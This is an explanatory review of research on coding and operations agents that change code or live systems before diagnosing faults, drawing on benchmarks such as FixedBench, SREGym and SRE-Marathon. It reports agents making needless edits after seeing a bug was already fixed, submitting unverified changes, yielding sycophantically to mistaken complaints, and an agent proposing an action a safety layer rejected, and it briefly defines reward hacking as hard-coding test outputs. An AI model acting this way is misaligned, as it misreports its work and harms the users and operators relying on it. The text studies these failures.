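# Fixing before diagnosing: why coding and operations agents repair faults too early, and how they could be trained to investigate first

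## What does it mean to fix a fault too early?

Premature fixing means changing a program or a running system while evidence that is easy to get could still change which action is best. Human engineers do this, and so do the AI agents that now do some of their maintenance work. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a shell, a file editor or the console of a server cluster, reads the results, and chooses its next call. Companies give agents two main kinds of repair work. Coding agents receive a bug report and return a patch, which is a set of changes to the source code. Operations agents receive an alert about a problem in a live service, such as a sudden rise in failed requests, and try to restore the service.

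### How an agent handles a bug report or an alert

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message, possibly after hundreds of calls. The ordered record of actions and results is the agent's trajectory, and it is the main evidence of what information an agent had when it changed something.

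An agent handling a bug report carefully reads the report, searches for the relevant code, reproduces the failure by running something that triggers it, edits the source, runs tests and submits the patch, in that order. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two older models in the same harness on a one-line fault in the Django web framework, which made a formatting function drop decimal precision. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the failure, made one edit, ran several rounds of checks and submitted a working patch after 37 actions. GPT-4 took 36 actions and also found the right file, but it edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

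An agent responding to an alert needs different tools from one fixing code. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 simulated failures in live server clusters. An agent there can query performance metrics, search logs, follow a request from one service to the next, and run commands that inspect or change the cluster. It submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system and signals when it has finished. The agents tested ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before first trying to fix the fault. A command that changes a live cluster takes effect at once, whereas an edit to source code usually sits in a private copy until someone accepts the patch.

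### What the training reward measures

Much of an agent's skill at this work comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and updates to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks the score usually comes from tests that the agent cannot see. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the standard recipe as a reward of 1 if the final patch passes every test and 0 otherwise:

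R(s) = o₁(s) × o₂(s) × … × oₘ(s)

Here s is the state of the code at the end of the run, m is the number of tests, and each o is 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails, so one failed test makes the whole product zero. Some of the tests are fail-to-pass tests, which represent the reported failure because they fail on the original code and should pass after the patch. The rest are pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and should keep passing, so they detect damage to existing behaviour. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same all-or-nothing rule, and *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives +1 for success and −1 for anything else.

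The formula does not account for the steps that led to the patch. A patch based on forty steps of investigation earns the same reward as one based on a guess if both pass. Investigation can still increase the reward indirectly by raising the chance of passing, but it adds nothing when a shallow patch would also pass.

### The terms

Engineers who study dependable systems have long distinguished failures from their causes. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the bad internal state behind the failure. Users see the failure, but the fault may be in another part of the system and may lie dormant for a long time before it does any harm. As "adjudged" implies, naming the fault is a judgement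 that needs support. A diagnosis is a judgement that names a cause, accounts for the failure and has evidence behind it.

An intervention is any action that changes the code or the running system, rather than just reading or testing it. Some interventions are mitigations, which Mace (2020) defines in *Generic mitigations* as actions that reduce the impact of a breakage. Her most common example is a rollback, a return to an earlier version known to work. A repair removes the fault. Either can happen without the other. A rollback restores the service but leaves the faulty code to cause problems in the next release, and a repair to the source code doesn't help users until someone deploys it.

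Using these terms, a reader can test whether a trajectory contains a premature fix. The reader stops at the first change that the agent keeps and lists the checks that the agent could have run with its tools and permissions but had not. For each check, the reader then lists the possible results and the action each would justify. If every result would justify the same action, the agent lost nothing by skipping the check. If a plausible result would justify a different action, and the check would have taken little effort compared with the harm of acting wrongly, the fix was premature. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) gives this idea a formal basis by comparing the expected cost of observing a broken device first with that of starting repairs at once.

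Researchers can also build the test into a task. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents bug reports about faults that the code no longer contained. With little effort, an agent could try to reproduce the failure or read the change history, and either check would show that it should leave the code unchanged instead of editing it.

Whether a fix is premature doesn't depend on its outcome, since a guess can turn out to be right, or on how early in the run it comes. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested every intermediate patch that its agents produced. The first source edit came at a median step of 9 to 45, depending on the model and benchmark. In runs that ever reached a correct patch, that first edit was already correct 38 to 82 percent of the time. "Correct" means only that the patch passed the benchmark's tests, so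 the figure doesn't show how many of those edits rested on a diagnosis. According to *PAUSE* (2026), agents make their first source edit at a median of 60 percent of the way through a run, after a good deal of exploration and testing. Even so, an edit at step 45 is premature if the agent did not investigate the deciding question in the previous 44 steps.

### A worked example: the checkout page

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop reports that the checkout page crashes. The error log shows that the function that adds up the basket received an empty value where it needed a price. A coding agent reads the report, finds the line and adds a guard that counts an empty price as zero. It then loads the page with an unpriced product, sees no crash and submits the patch. The hidden fail-to-pass test checks only that the page loads when a price is empty, so the patch passes. All the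 other tests still pass, and the reward is 1.

The empty price came from a data migration. A script is converting the prices in the shop's product table from text to numbers, one batch an hour. Some suppliers write prices with a decimal comma, as in 12,50, but the script handles only decimal points and leaves those prices blank. Before the patch, a customer with one of these products in the basket saw a crash. After the patch, the customer gets the product for free, the script keeps blanking prices every hour, and there is no longer a crash to alert the staff.

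Two explanations fitted the report when it came in. The shop might list some products without a price, such as free samples, in which case the page should handle them. Or something might be erasing prices that every product should have. Reproducing the crash doesn't show which explanation is right, because the page crashes on an empty price either way. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run live services, recommends tests with mutually exclusive alternatives, so that one result rules one group of hypotheses in and another out. Several such tests were available here.

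| Check | Result if the page is at fault | Result if something is erasing prices |
|---|---|---|
| Read the product specification | It allows products without a price | Every product must have a price |
| Look up the crashing product in last week's backup | The price is empty there too | The price is 12,50 |
| Count empty prices in the backup and today | The same dozen both times | None last week, 340 today |
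| List recent releases and scheduled jobs | Nothing new writes to the price field | The migration began on the day of the first crash |
| Run the migration script on a copy of one backup record | The price survives | The price comes out blank |

The backup lookup is a good place to start because it is one read-only query that takes seconds, and its two possible results are hard to confuse. The list of recent changes is nearly as good because, according to Google, a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a configuration change.

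The right action depends on the result. If the shop sells unpriced products, the guard is the repair. If something is erasing prices, the agent should get the migration paused as a mitigation, then make the script accept decimal commas and restore the lost prices. A guard might still be worth adding, though one that refuses to sell an unpriced product would be safer than one that gives it away. The fix was premature because the agent intervened when a query taking a few seconds could have changed what it did. Even if the empty prices had turned out to be legitimate, the fix would have been premature, and the agent would have been right by luck.

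Whether a fix is too early depends on what the harness allows the agent to do. An agent that has only the source code cannot query the shop's database or its backups. It can still search the code for everything that writes to the price field, find the migration script and run it on a sample record.

Guards of this kind appear in real evaluations. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) studied faults in which a program may meet an empty value where it needs a real one. The tools it used for comparison gained an apparent advantage largely from guards and similar statements that silenced errors "without addressing their underlying cause". In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that agents repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, stopped 74 percent of them at the first attempt, but only about 20 percent of their patches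 closely matched the developers' own fix. This gap overstates the number of shallow patches, because the comparison required the same structure and logic, and a sound repair can take another form. Some developers now instruct repair agents to look for the cause first, as in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), which directs its agent to trace bad data upstream to where it arises and to guard the crash site only as a last resort.

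### What premature fixing is not

An agent can investigate properly and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Suppose it had run the checks and found misleading records: an outdated specification allows unpriced products, the backup carries the wrong date, and the job list omits the migration. If the agent then concludes that the page is at fault, it is mistaken, but it did not skip an easy check that would have corrected the diagnosis. More accurate records would have helped it more than further investigation.

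Some real trajectories are hard to classify. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a fault in the plotting library matplotlib that doubled a figure's resolution each time a user with a high-resolution screen saved and reloaded it. The best agent worked for 61 steps, found the right file and identified the doubling, then edited four files in the display code. The developers' three-line fix changed what the library saves. The agent did not rush, but the run may still count as premature if a quick look at the saved value would have moved the agent away from the display code.

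An agent can also diagnose a fault correctly and then write a bad patch. It might trace the blank prices to the decimal comma and then make the script delete every comma, which turns 12,50 into 1250. The agent investigated well enough but needed to test its repair. Repairs to live systems can also fail after a correct diagnosis. When the agents that Clark and colleagues tested had diagnosed a failure correctly, they mitigated it in only 68 to 89 percent of runs, depending on the agent and on whether unrelated disturbances were present.

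Fixing a fault too early is also different from reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers did not intend. An agent that writes code to recognise the test's product and return a fixed total is deliberately gaming the tests, whereas the agent that added the guard made an honest but hasty attempt at the task.

Acting quickly can also be right, Mace argues, because an outage harms users for as long as it lasts, and rolling back or diverting traffic can end the harm before anyone fully understands the cause. In the shop, pausing the migration on suspicion alone would be a sensible first move, since every further batch may destroy more prices and the script can resume later.

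## How often do coding agents edit code without understanding the problem?

Researchers have to estimate indirectly how often agents edit code without understanding the problem, because a patch doesn't show what the agent understood. Some give agents a bug report that calls for no change. In these tests, agents still edited working code in a third or more of runs. Others examine failed repairs to find where they went wrong. The agents had usually found the right file, so poor searching can't explain most of these failures.

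### Bug reports about code that already works

Gloaguen and colleagues' benchmark, FixedBench, gives agents bug reports about faults that the code no longer contains. The researchers drew its 200 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks based on real GitHub reports. Before each run, they applied the developers' own fix, so the right answer is an empty patch. The scoring ignores changes to tests, comments and documentation, but counts any other change to the code as a failure, even a harmless one. Reports of bugs that have already been fixed are common in practice. The paper cites earlier research in which duplicates made up as much as 49 percent of all bug reports.

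The five models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, each run in its own company's harness. Conditions favoured the agents because the software was ready to run and the fix was the latest entry in the project's change history. Given only the bug report, the agents still made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

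Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The "issue" prompt contained only the bug report. In the "edit" prompt, they told the agent to edit the code to address the report, and in the "reproduce" prompt, they told it to reproduce the issue before fixing it. In the "abstain or fix" prompt, they also told it to reproduce the issue first, but to report if the issue was no longer present and, in that case, make no changes. The table compares how often each model left the fixed code alone with how often it repaired the same kind of bug in the original, unfixed code.

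| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6: repaired unfixed code | GPT-5.4 mini: repaired unfixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6's score and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 13 points. Adding explicit permission to stop raised the scores by 15.5 and 28 points over the plain report. It caused no detectable drop in genuine repairs, since the margins of error in the last two columns overlap for each model.

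Making the evidence easier or harder to get also had a smaller effect. When the researchers deleted the change history and left the agent to install the software itself, Sonnet 4.6 left the already fixed code alone in 50.0 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 52.5 percent. When they added a ready-made test for the reported bug, which would pass when run, the figures rose to 72.7 and 70.0 percent. More than a quarter of runs still ended in an unneeded edit, even though a single test could have shown that the bug was gone.

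Extra reasoning helped very little. When GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort went from low to extra high, the share of runs in which it left the code alone rose from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, well within the margin of error. The share was 60.5 percent in the main experiment, which also used extra-high effort, so two results at the same setting differ by more than the apparent gain. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the problem is how agents understand the task rather than too little deliberation. However, they varied the effort of only one small model, and larger models might respond differently.

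### What the agents had checked before editing

The researchers also examined Sonnet 4.6's runs. They read 50 trajectories to define ten kinds of behaviour, then had GPT-5.4 label the rest. Compared with human labels, 80.5 percent of GPT-5.4's labels were correct, and it found 75 percent of the behaviours that people marked, so the figures below are approximate.

With the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 130 runs and made an unneeded edit in 70. It had tried to reproduce the bug before any edit in 49.2 percent of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 30.0 percent of those where it edited. It had looked at the change history in 63.8 and 31.4 percent respectively. So in about 49 of this model's 70 failures, or 70 percent, it edited the code without first trying to reproduce the bug. This is the most direct estimate in any of these studies of how many failures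 involve editing before an easy and decisive check.

This figure may overstate the problem, because some of those 49 runs may have included a look at the change history. Half of the successful runs also skipped reproducing the bug, and the agent found out some other way that it was gone. The comparison also doesn't prove that reproducing the bug would have prevented the edit, because tasks where the bug is hard to trigger may also be ones where the code looks wrong.

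In other runs, the agent acknowledged that the bug was already fixed but edited the code anyway. This happened in 25.7 percent of the runs with an unneeded edit, or about 18 of 70. The reproduce prompt made it more common. With that prompt, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5 percent of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent, so in at least 14 percent of runs it edited despite its own finding. ETH SRI, the research group behind the benchmark, describes one such case on its blog. The model GLM-5 discovered that an earlier change had fixed the reported issue, then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist and submitted that change without checking whether it had any effect.

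These edits show action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing is correct. They don't fit the definition of premature fixing, because the agent had already seen the evidence that should have stopped it. In 87.1 percent of the runs with unneeded edits, Sonnet 4.6 changed code for a problem similar to the reported one instead of the reported one itself. In 47.1 percent of them, it made a change that didn't affect what the program did, although the labelling model applied this label more often than people did.

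### Code that an earlier patch had only partly fixed

An agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score on the 200 tasks. To detect such agents, Gloaguen and colleagues added 150 cases in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had already tried and failed to fix the bug. In these cases, the agent needs to notice that the earlier patch is wrong and write a better one.

Given the plain report, Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code unchanged in 70.7 percent of these cases and repaired it in 8.7 percent. GPT-5.4 mini left it unchanged in 77.3 percent and repaired it in 5.3 percent. The bugs were hard, but without the bad patch in place the two models had repaired 27.3 and 24.4 percent of them, respectively. The abstain-or-fix prompt, which had helped a lot on fixed code, lowered the repair rates further, to 6.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.9 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. With that prompt, Sonnet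 4.6 left the faulty code unchanged in 81.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6 percent.

With the plain report, both models left broken code alone more often than they left correct code alone. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an agent's decision to edit was a poor guide to whether the code needed editing. Part of the reason may be that the agents checked only the example in the bug report. An incomplete patch can make that example work while similar inputs still fail, and an agent that stops at the first successful run will miss them. An agent that leaves the code alone for this reason has also failed to investigate, but a benchmark that counted only unneeded edits would record its inaction as good behaviour.

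FixedBench is also limited because all its tasks come from popular Python projects and every report in its main test is out of date, whereas a maintenance agent would see a mixture of outdated and current reports. The 35 to 65 percent range therefore measures how often agents edit code when no edit is needed, not what share of their patches in everyday work are needless.

### Questions that agents answer with code

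In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar habit in a task where nobody had asked for a patch. They collected 500 questions from GitHub Discussions, a forum where developers ask how a project works, and put them to 20 models running in Claude Code. They chose discussions because most lack the error messages and file names that often lead straight to the suspect code in bug reports. Without these clues, the agent has to work out how the project fits together. A judge model scored each answer against a checklist of facts from the answer the developers had accepted. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 62.7 percent.

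The paper uses "edit bias" to mean proposing code changes before understanding the existing design. To measure it, the researchers collected three models' answers that scored below 60 percent and had another model sort them into five types of failure. Edit bias accounted for 10.4 percent of GPT-5.2's low-scoring answers, 13.0 percent of a Claude model's and 24.0 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's. On average, misreading the relevant code was about twice as common, at 32.7 percent, and vague or incomplete explanations made up 28.2 percent. The researchers checked by hand the answers labelled as edit bias, which would catch false positives but not cases the model had labelled as another type of failure.

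In one example, a user of adk-python asked the developers to add a setting for where the program saves its logs, because it was crashing on Windows, where it lacked permission to create a symbolic link (a small file that points to another file). GPT-5.2 wrote a detailed plan for the setting, but moving the logs would not have stopped the crash. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it. Both answers change the code, so GPT-5.2's mistake was failing to ask why the user wanted the setting. But the user did request it, so obedience explains GPT-5.2's answer just as well as a bias towards editing does.

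The percentages in *RepoProbe* are shares of low-scoring answers to questions. The agents weren't repairing anything, so the percentages don't measure how often a repair agent edits too soon. They suggest that agents regularly propose code too early, but less often than they misunderstand code they have read.

### Repairs that fail after the agent finds the right code

Studies of failed repairs focus more on what happens later in a run. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses. It compared the files and functions each agent viewed and edited with those the developers changed to fix the bug. It classed a failure as one of searching or reading if the agent had viewed fewer than half of the relevant files or functions, and as editing in the wrong place if the agent had viewed enough of them but edited fewer than half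 of the right functions. In the remaining failures, the agent had edited enough of the right functions, but its patch didn't work.

The table shows results for the five stronger models in one harness, SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a benchmark of 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: too little relevant code viewed | SWE-bench Verified: right functions, wrong patch | PolyBench Verified: too little relevant code viewed | PolyBench Verified: right functions, wrong patch |
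|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.0% | 68.1% | 60.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.6% | 69.1% | 57.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.8% | 66.8% | 67.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.9% | 64.7% | 64.1% | 24.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, about two thirds of the failures came after the agent had found and edited the right functions. The paper's range is 60 to 69 percent when a second harness is included. On PolyBench Verified, by contrast, the agent hadn't viewed enough of the relevant code in most failures. The claim that capable agents fail late therefore holds for one widely used set of Python tasks but may not hold for other kinds of software.

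Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which a SWE-agent run on SWE-bench Verified had edited the right functions. In the largest group, 39.7 percent, the agent reached the right code and then overwrote or abandoned its own progress, which they call coherence collapse. In most of these runs, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, and none of those edits remained in the final patch. In a smaller group of 97 runs, an intermediate edit resembled the developers' fix, but the agent later spoiled it. Five of those edits were identical to the developers' fix and passed the full tests when the researchers submitted them separately.

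Coherence collapse accounts for 22.6 percent of SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified. The 97 spoiled fixes make up about 6 percent. Haste at the start explains these failures least well, because the agent had already written something close to a solution. Repeated edits that all disappear are more ambiguous, because the agent may have understood the fault and lost track of it, or may have been guessing from the beginning.

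The method can't separate these possibilities. It records where an agent looked and what it edited, but not directly whether the agent reproduced the bug or had a theory of the cause. An agent can edit the right function on a hunch. The "too little relevant code viewed" columns don't measure haste either, because an agent can miss the right function after a long and careful search. Kim and colleagues' results therefore can't show what share of failures came from acting early.

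*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three older agents. On SWE-bench Lite, another selection of the same kind of task, 72 to 81 percent of the failed patches changed every file that the developers had changed, compared with 59 to 67 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The results also show that editing the same code as the developers is a weak test of understanding, because an agent can often repair a fault somewhere else. Only 21 to 34 percent of the patches that passed the tests changed all the functions that the developers had changed.

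Failed runs were also 13 to 83 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. The extra length doesn't rule out premature editing, because an agent that edits on a bad guess at step 10 may spend the next hundred steps dealing with the consequences.

One of the paper's case studies shows how that can happen even after agents reproduce a bug. The mathematics library SymPy returned a wrong answer when dividing polynomials, and three agents, OpenHands, Prometheus and SWE-agent, all reproduced the error. SWE-agent suspected that the library was using the wrong kind of division and wrote a patch that worked. The other two attributed the error to the handling of symbolic values. When their changes led to new errors, they added more code to handle those and never revisited their original diagnosis. As with the checkout crash, reproducing the error didn't settle which explanation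 was right. The paper gives case studies of this kind rather than a count, so it too doesn't show what share of failures came from acting early.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring haste because it counts what agents did as well as where they did it. The study ran four agents on 372 Java bugs whose repairs require coordinated changes in several places. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, repaired 42 percent of them. In its successful runs, 25.6 percent of its actions were edits and 22.8 percent were tests. In its failed runs, 41.7 percent were edits and 17.0 percent were tests. The most common sequence in failed runs was consecutive edits with no build or test in between, which occurred at more than twice the rate in successful runs.

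Claude Code failed in the opposite way. It repaired 93 percent of the bugs, and in its roughly 25 failed runs it edited less and searched the code more than usual. The researchers call Gemini CLI's pattern "over-modification without validation" and Claude Code's "over-exploration without action". Gemini CLI's numbers are consistent with hasty editing, but it is unclear whether the extra edits caused the failures, since an agent whose first patch fails will naturally make more edits. Calculating a rate of premature fixing from these percentages would require knowing what each agent had established before its first edit.

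### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these studies have since been replaced. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Five of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in the experiment had no planted defect, and each model reviewed each of these five times. Haiku 4.5 made unneeded code edits in 64 percent of these runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all of them and Fable 5.1 in 80 percent. Fable 5.1 deleted the new feature in its other runs, so neither of the newer models ever left a correct change as it was.

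These rates are worse than those in FixedBench, but the test also pushed the agents harder towards editing. The prompt told them to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, and they couldn't compile the code or run its tests to check a suspicion. When an external checker reported nothing to fix, the agents made no code edits. The test also covered only five pull requests, and Wynter's company sells the checker. The experiment shows that newer models can still edit correct code very readily, but not how often they do so in normal use.

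Mistaken user complaints can have the same effect as outdated bug reports. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after 56 to 80 percent of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Under rules telling agents to stand firm, one model made the opposite error and left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports about unfinished work. The abstain-or-fix prompt had similarly made agents too passive about faulty patches.

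*DoGBench* (2026) tests the same decision for documentation, where the agent must judge whether a change to the software calls for a change to the user guide. No edit was needed in 35 of its 117 test cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly left the guide unchanged in 17 of those 35, and GLM 5.2 did so in 29. In the other 82 cases, GLM 5.2 missed 13 of the needed updates and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 4. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 84 percent for GLM 5.2 and 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of the difference between them was in how readily they edited.

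The most favourable evidence about recent models comes from successful repairs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The researchers removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests to see whether the patch still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11 percent of the code blocks in a patch were unnecessary. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers did, but under a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour on extra inputs, the developers left less on average. Agents wrote 83 percent of the unneeded code while making the fix itself and only 4 percent while exploring or debugging, so code left over from experiments is a minor part of the problem.

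By design, the analysis excludes all failed repairs, where a wrong first guess would do the most damage. It also measures whether the tests need a piece of code, not whether the agent understood the fault. The guard on the checkout page would count as fully necessary, because the page would crash again without it.

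## What happens when agents repair live systems?

A command to a running service affects users at once, unlike an edit to source code, and it can destroy the evidence needed to find the fault. If a service has slowed down because its memory is filling up, a restart will make it fast again but erase the memory contents that could have shown what was filling it. In the SREGym experiments, Clark and colleagues found that restart commands made up 29 to 40 percent of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made to the cluster.

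An operator can usually reverse a configuration change, but some actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no surviving backup. Live systems also change on their own, so a recovery after a restart doesn't prove that the restart worked. A network disturbance may happen to end just after the agent restarts something. A coding agent can check whether its fix worked by running the same test on the old and new code, but an operations agent often can't recreate the earlier conditions.

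### Diagnosis and mitigation in SREGym

Some benchmarks, such as Cloud-OpsBench, give agents a frozen snapshot of a failed system. SREGym runs working applications under simulated user traffic and plants faults in them, from a wrong network port to a disk that returns read errors. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times per problem, both with and without noise (short-lived disturbances unrelated to the fault). In the noisy runs, two kinds of disturbance appeared every five minutes and lasted two minutes each.

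In SREGym, the agent gets no feedback on whether its written diagnosis was right. After the repair, a program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed. "Mitigation" in SREGym therefore means removing the fault as well as stopping the harm.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the diagnosis by comparing it with a description of the planted fault and answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began, rather than one the fault affected. Three ask whether it identifies the kind of fault, with details such as the wrong port number. The other three ask whether it describes the extent of the damage correctly, without describing healthy components as faulty. A diagnosis needs seven yes answers to pass, so one that gets a whole group wrong will fail.

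To test the judge, the researchers had one expert label 100 diagnoses. The judge agreed with the expert on 95 percent of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.5 in this case. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, did less well as judges, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.76. The comparison depends on a single expert, and Sonnet 4.6 also powered two of the agents it graded, so its grades may have favoured them.

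The table lists the results without noise first, then those with noise. Stratus is an agent built for operations work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
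| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis score of every agent, by about 10 points in three of the four cases. It hardly affected mitigation scores, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which lost 17 points.

Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents mitigated the failure in 22 to 62 percent of runs, compared with 68 to 89 percent after a correct one. These lucky or belated recoveries made up between 16 and 36 percent of all successful mitigations, as subtracting the last column of the table from the one before it shows.

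Clark and colleagues saw agents restore a system after a wrong diagnosis in two ways. In some runs, the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that often works, without understanding the cause. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted after its first attempt, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. The second way amounts to diagnosis by trial and error on a live system, which exposes users to each failed trial.

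Recovering this way can take more work. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also ran 66 read-only commands during mitigation after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a correct one. In the other three Stratus configurations, the average number of attempts differed by about 0.1 or less, but in all four the agent read more after a wrong diagnosis.

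### How much a correct diagnosis helps

Agents succeeded at mitigation less often after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, by 25 to 46 percentage points. That gap probably overstates what a correct diagnosis contributes, because a hard problem can make both diagnosis and repair fail. Three of the four agents scored much lower on diagnosis and mitigation on the 13 problems with kinds of failure new to SREGym than on problems taken from older benchmarks. In the runs without noise, for example, Codex fell from 76.5 to 25.6 percent on diagnosis and from 66.7 to 41.0 percent on mitigation.

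Claude Code was an exception. Its diagnosis score fell from 74.5 percent on the old problems to 38.5 percent on the new ones, but the share of problems it mitigated rose slightly, from 71.6 to 74.4 percent. One explanation is that SREGym can mark a largely correct diagnosis as wrong. Some of the new problems involve a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed. Each has two interacting causes, such as a setting that makes services retry failed requests too aggressively and a limit on computing power. No agent identified both causes, but some restored the service by correcting the setting they had found and restarting the affected parts.

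The SREGym figures show that agents sometimes recover a system without a good diagnosis and often fail to recover it even with one. To measure the effect of diagnosis properly, researchers could give the same agent a correct diagnosis in some runs of a problem and a wrong one in others.

Individual runs show how a wrong diagnosis leads to useless repairs. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another component's low memory limit and raised it, which did nothing for the failed requests. In another problem, a component crashed because someone had changed the database password. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even after seeing that the component could reach the database over the network but couldn't log in. In one of these runs, the agent listed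 the password change as a possible cause several times but still settled on memory.

The agents usually ran many read-only commands before they changed anything. In the online shop, one more read-only command aimed at the failing component could have changed the decision.

### Continuous operation in SRE-Marathon

SREGym notifies the agent that something is wrong and waits for an answer. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a service for about 90 minutes, during which about 60 faults occurred. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, and six were often active at once. Every two minutes, a program prompted the agent with the alerts so far. The agent had to work out which alerts belonged together, find the causes and act.

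The score rewards progress in a fixed order. For each fault, a is 1 if the agent groups its alerts correctly, b is 1 if it names the faulty service and the exact item responsible, and c is 1 if it repairs the fault in time:

score = 100 × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3

Attempting a forbidden action halves the score, but none of the agents did so. The researchers tested ten methods, nine of them with each of two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The best method, which scored 41.3, groups alerts by fixed rules and prompts the model for a diagnosis and repair plan. The second-best, which scored 33.5, is a script that uses no language model and matches each type of alert to a standard action such as a rollback.

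Most of these points came from sorting alerts and finding faults. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults, and the methods succeeded at all three stages for only three faults across all the main runs.

Some agents located a fault but chose remedies that didn't work. In one run, a service had received a bad image tag, so the cluster was trying to start the wrong packaged version of the program. Claude Code, running one of the two inexpensive models, identified the right service, but then made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a third that the safety layer rejected. It reached the correct action, a rollback, at minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect. In another run with the same kind of fault, the best-scoring method rolled the service back within three minutes and it recovered.

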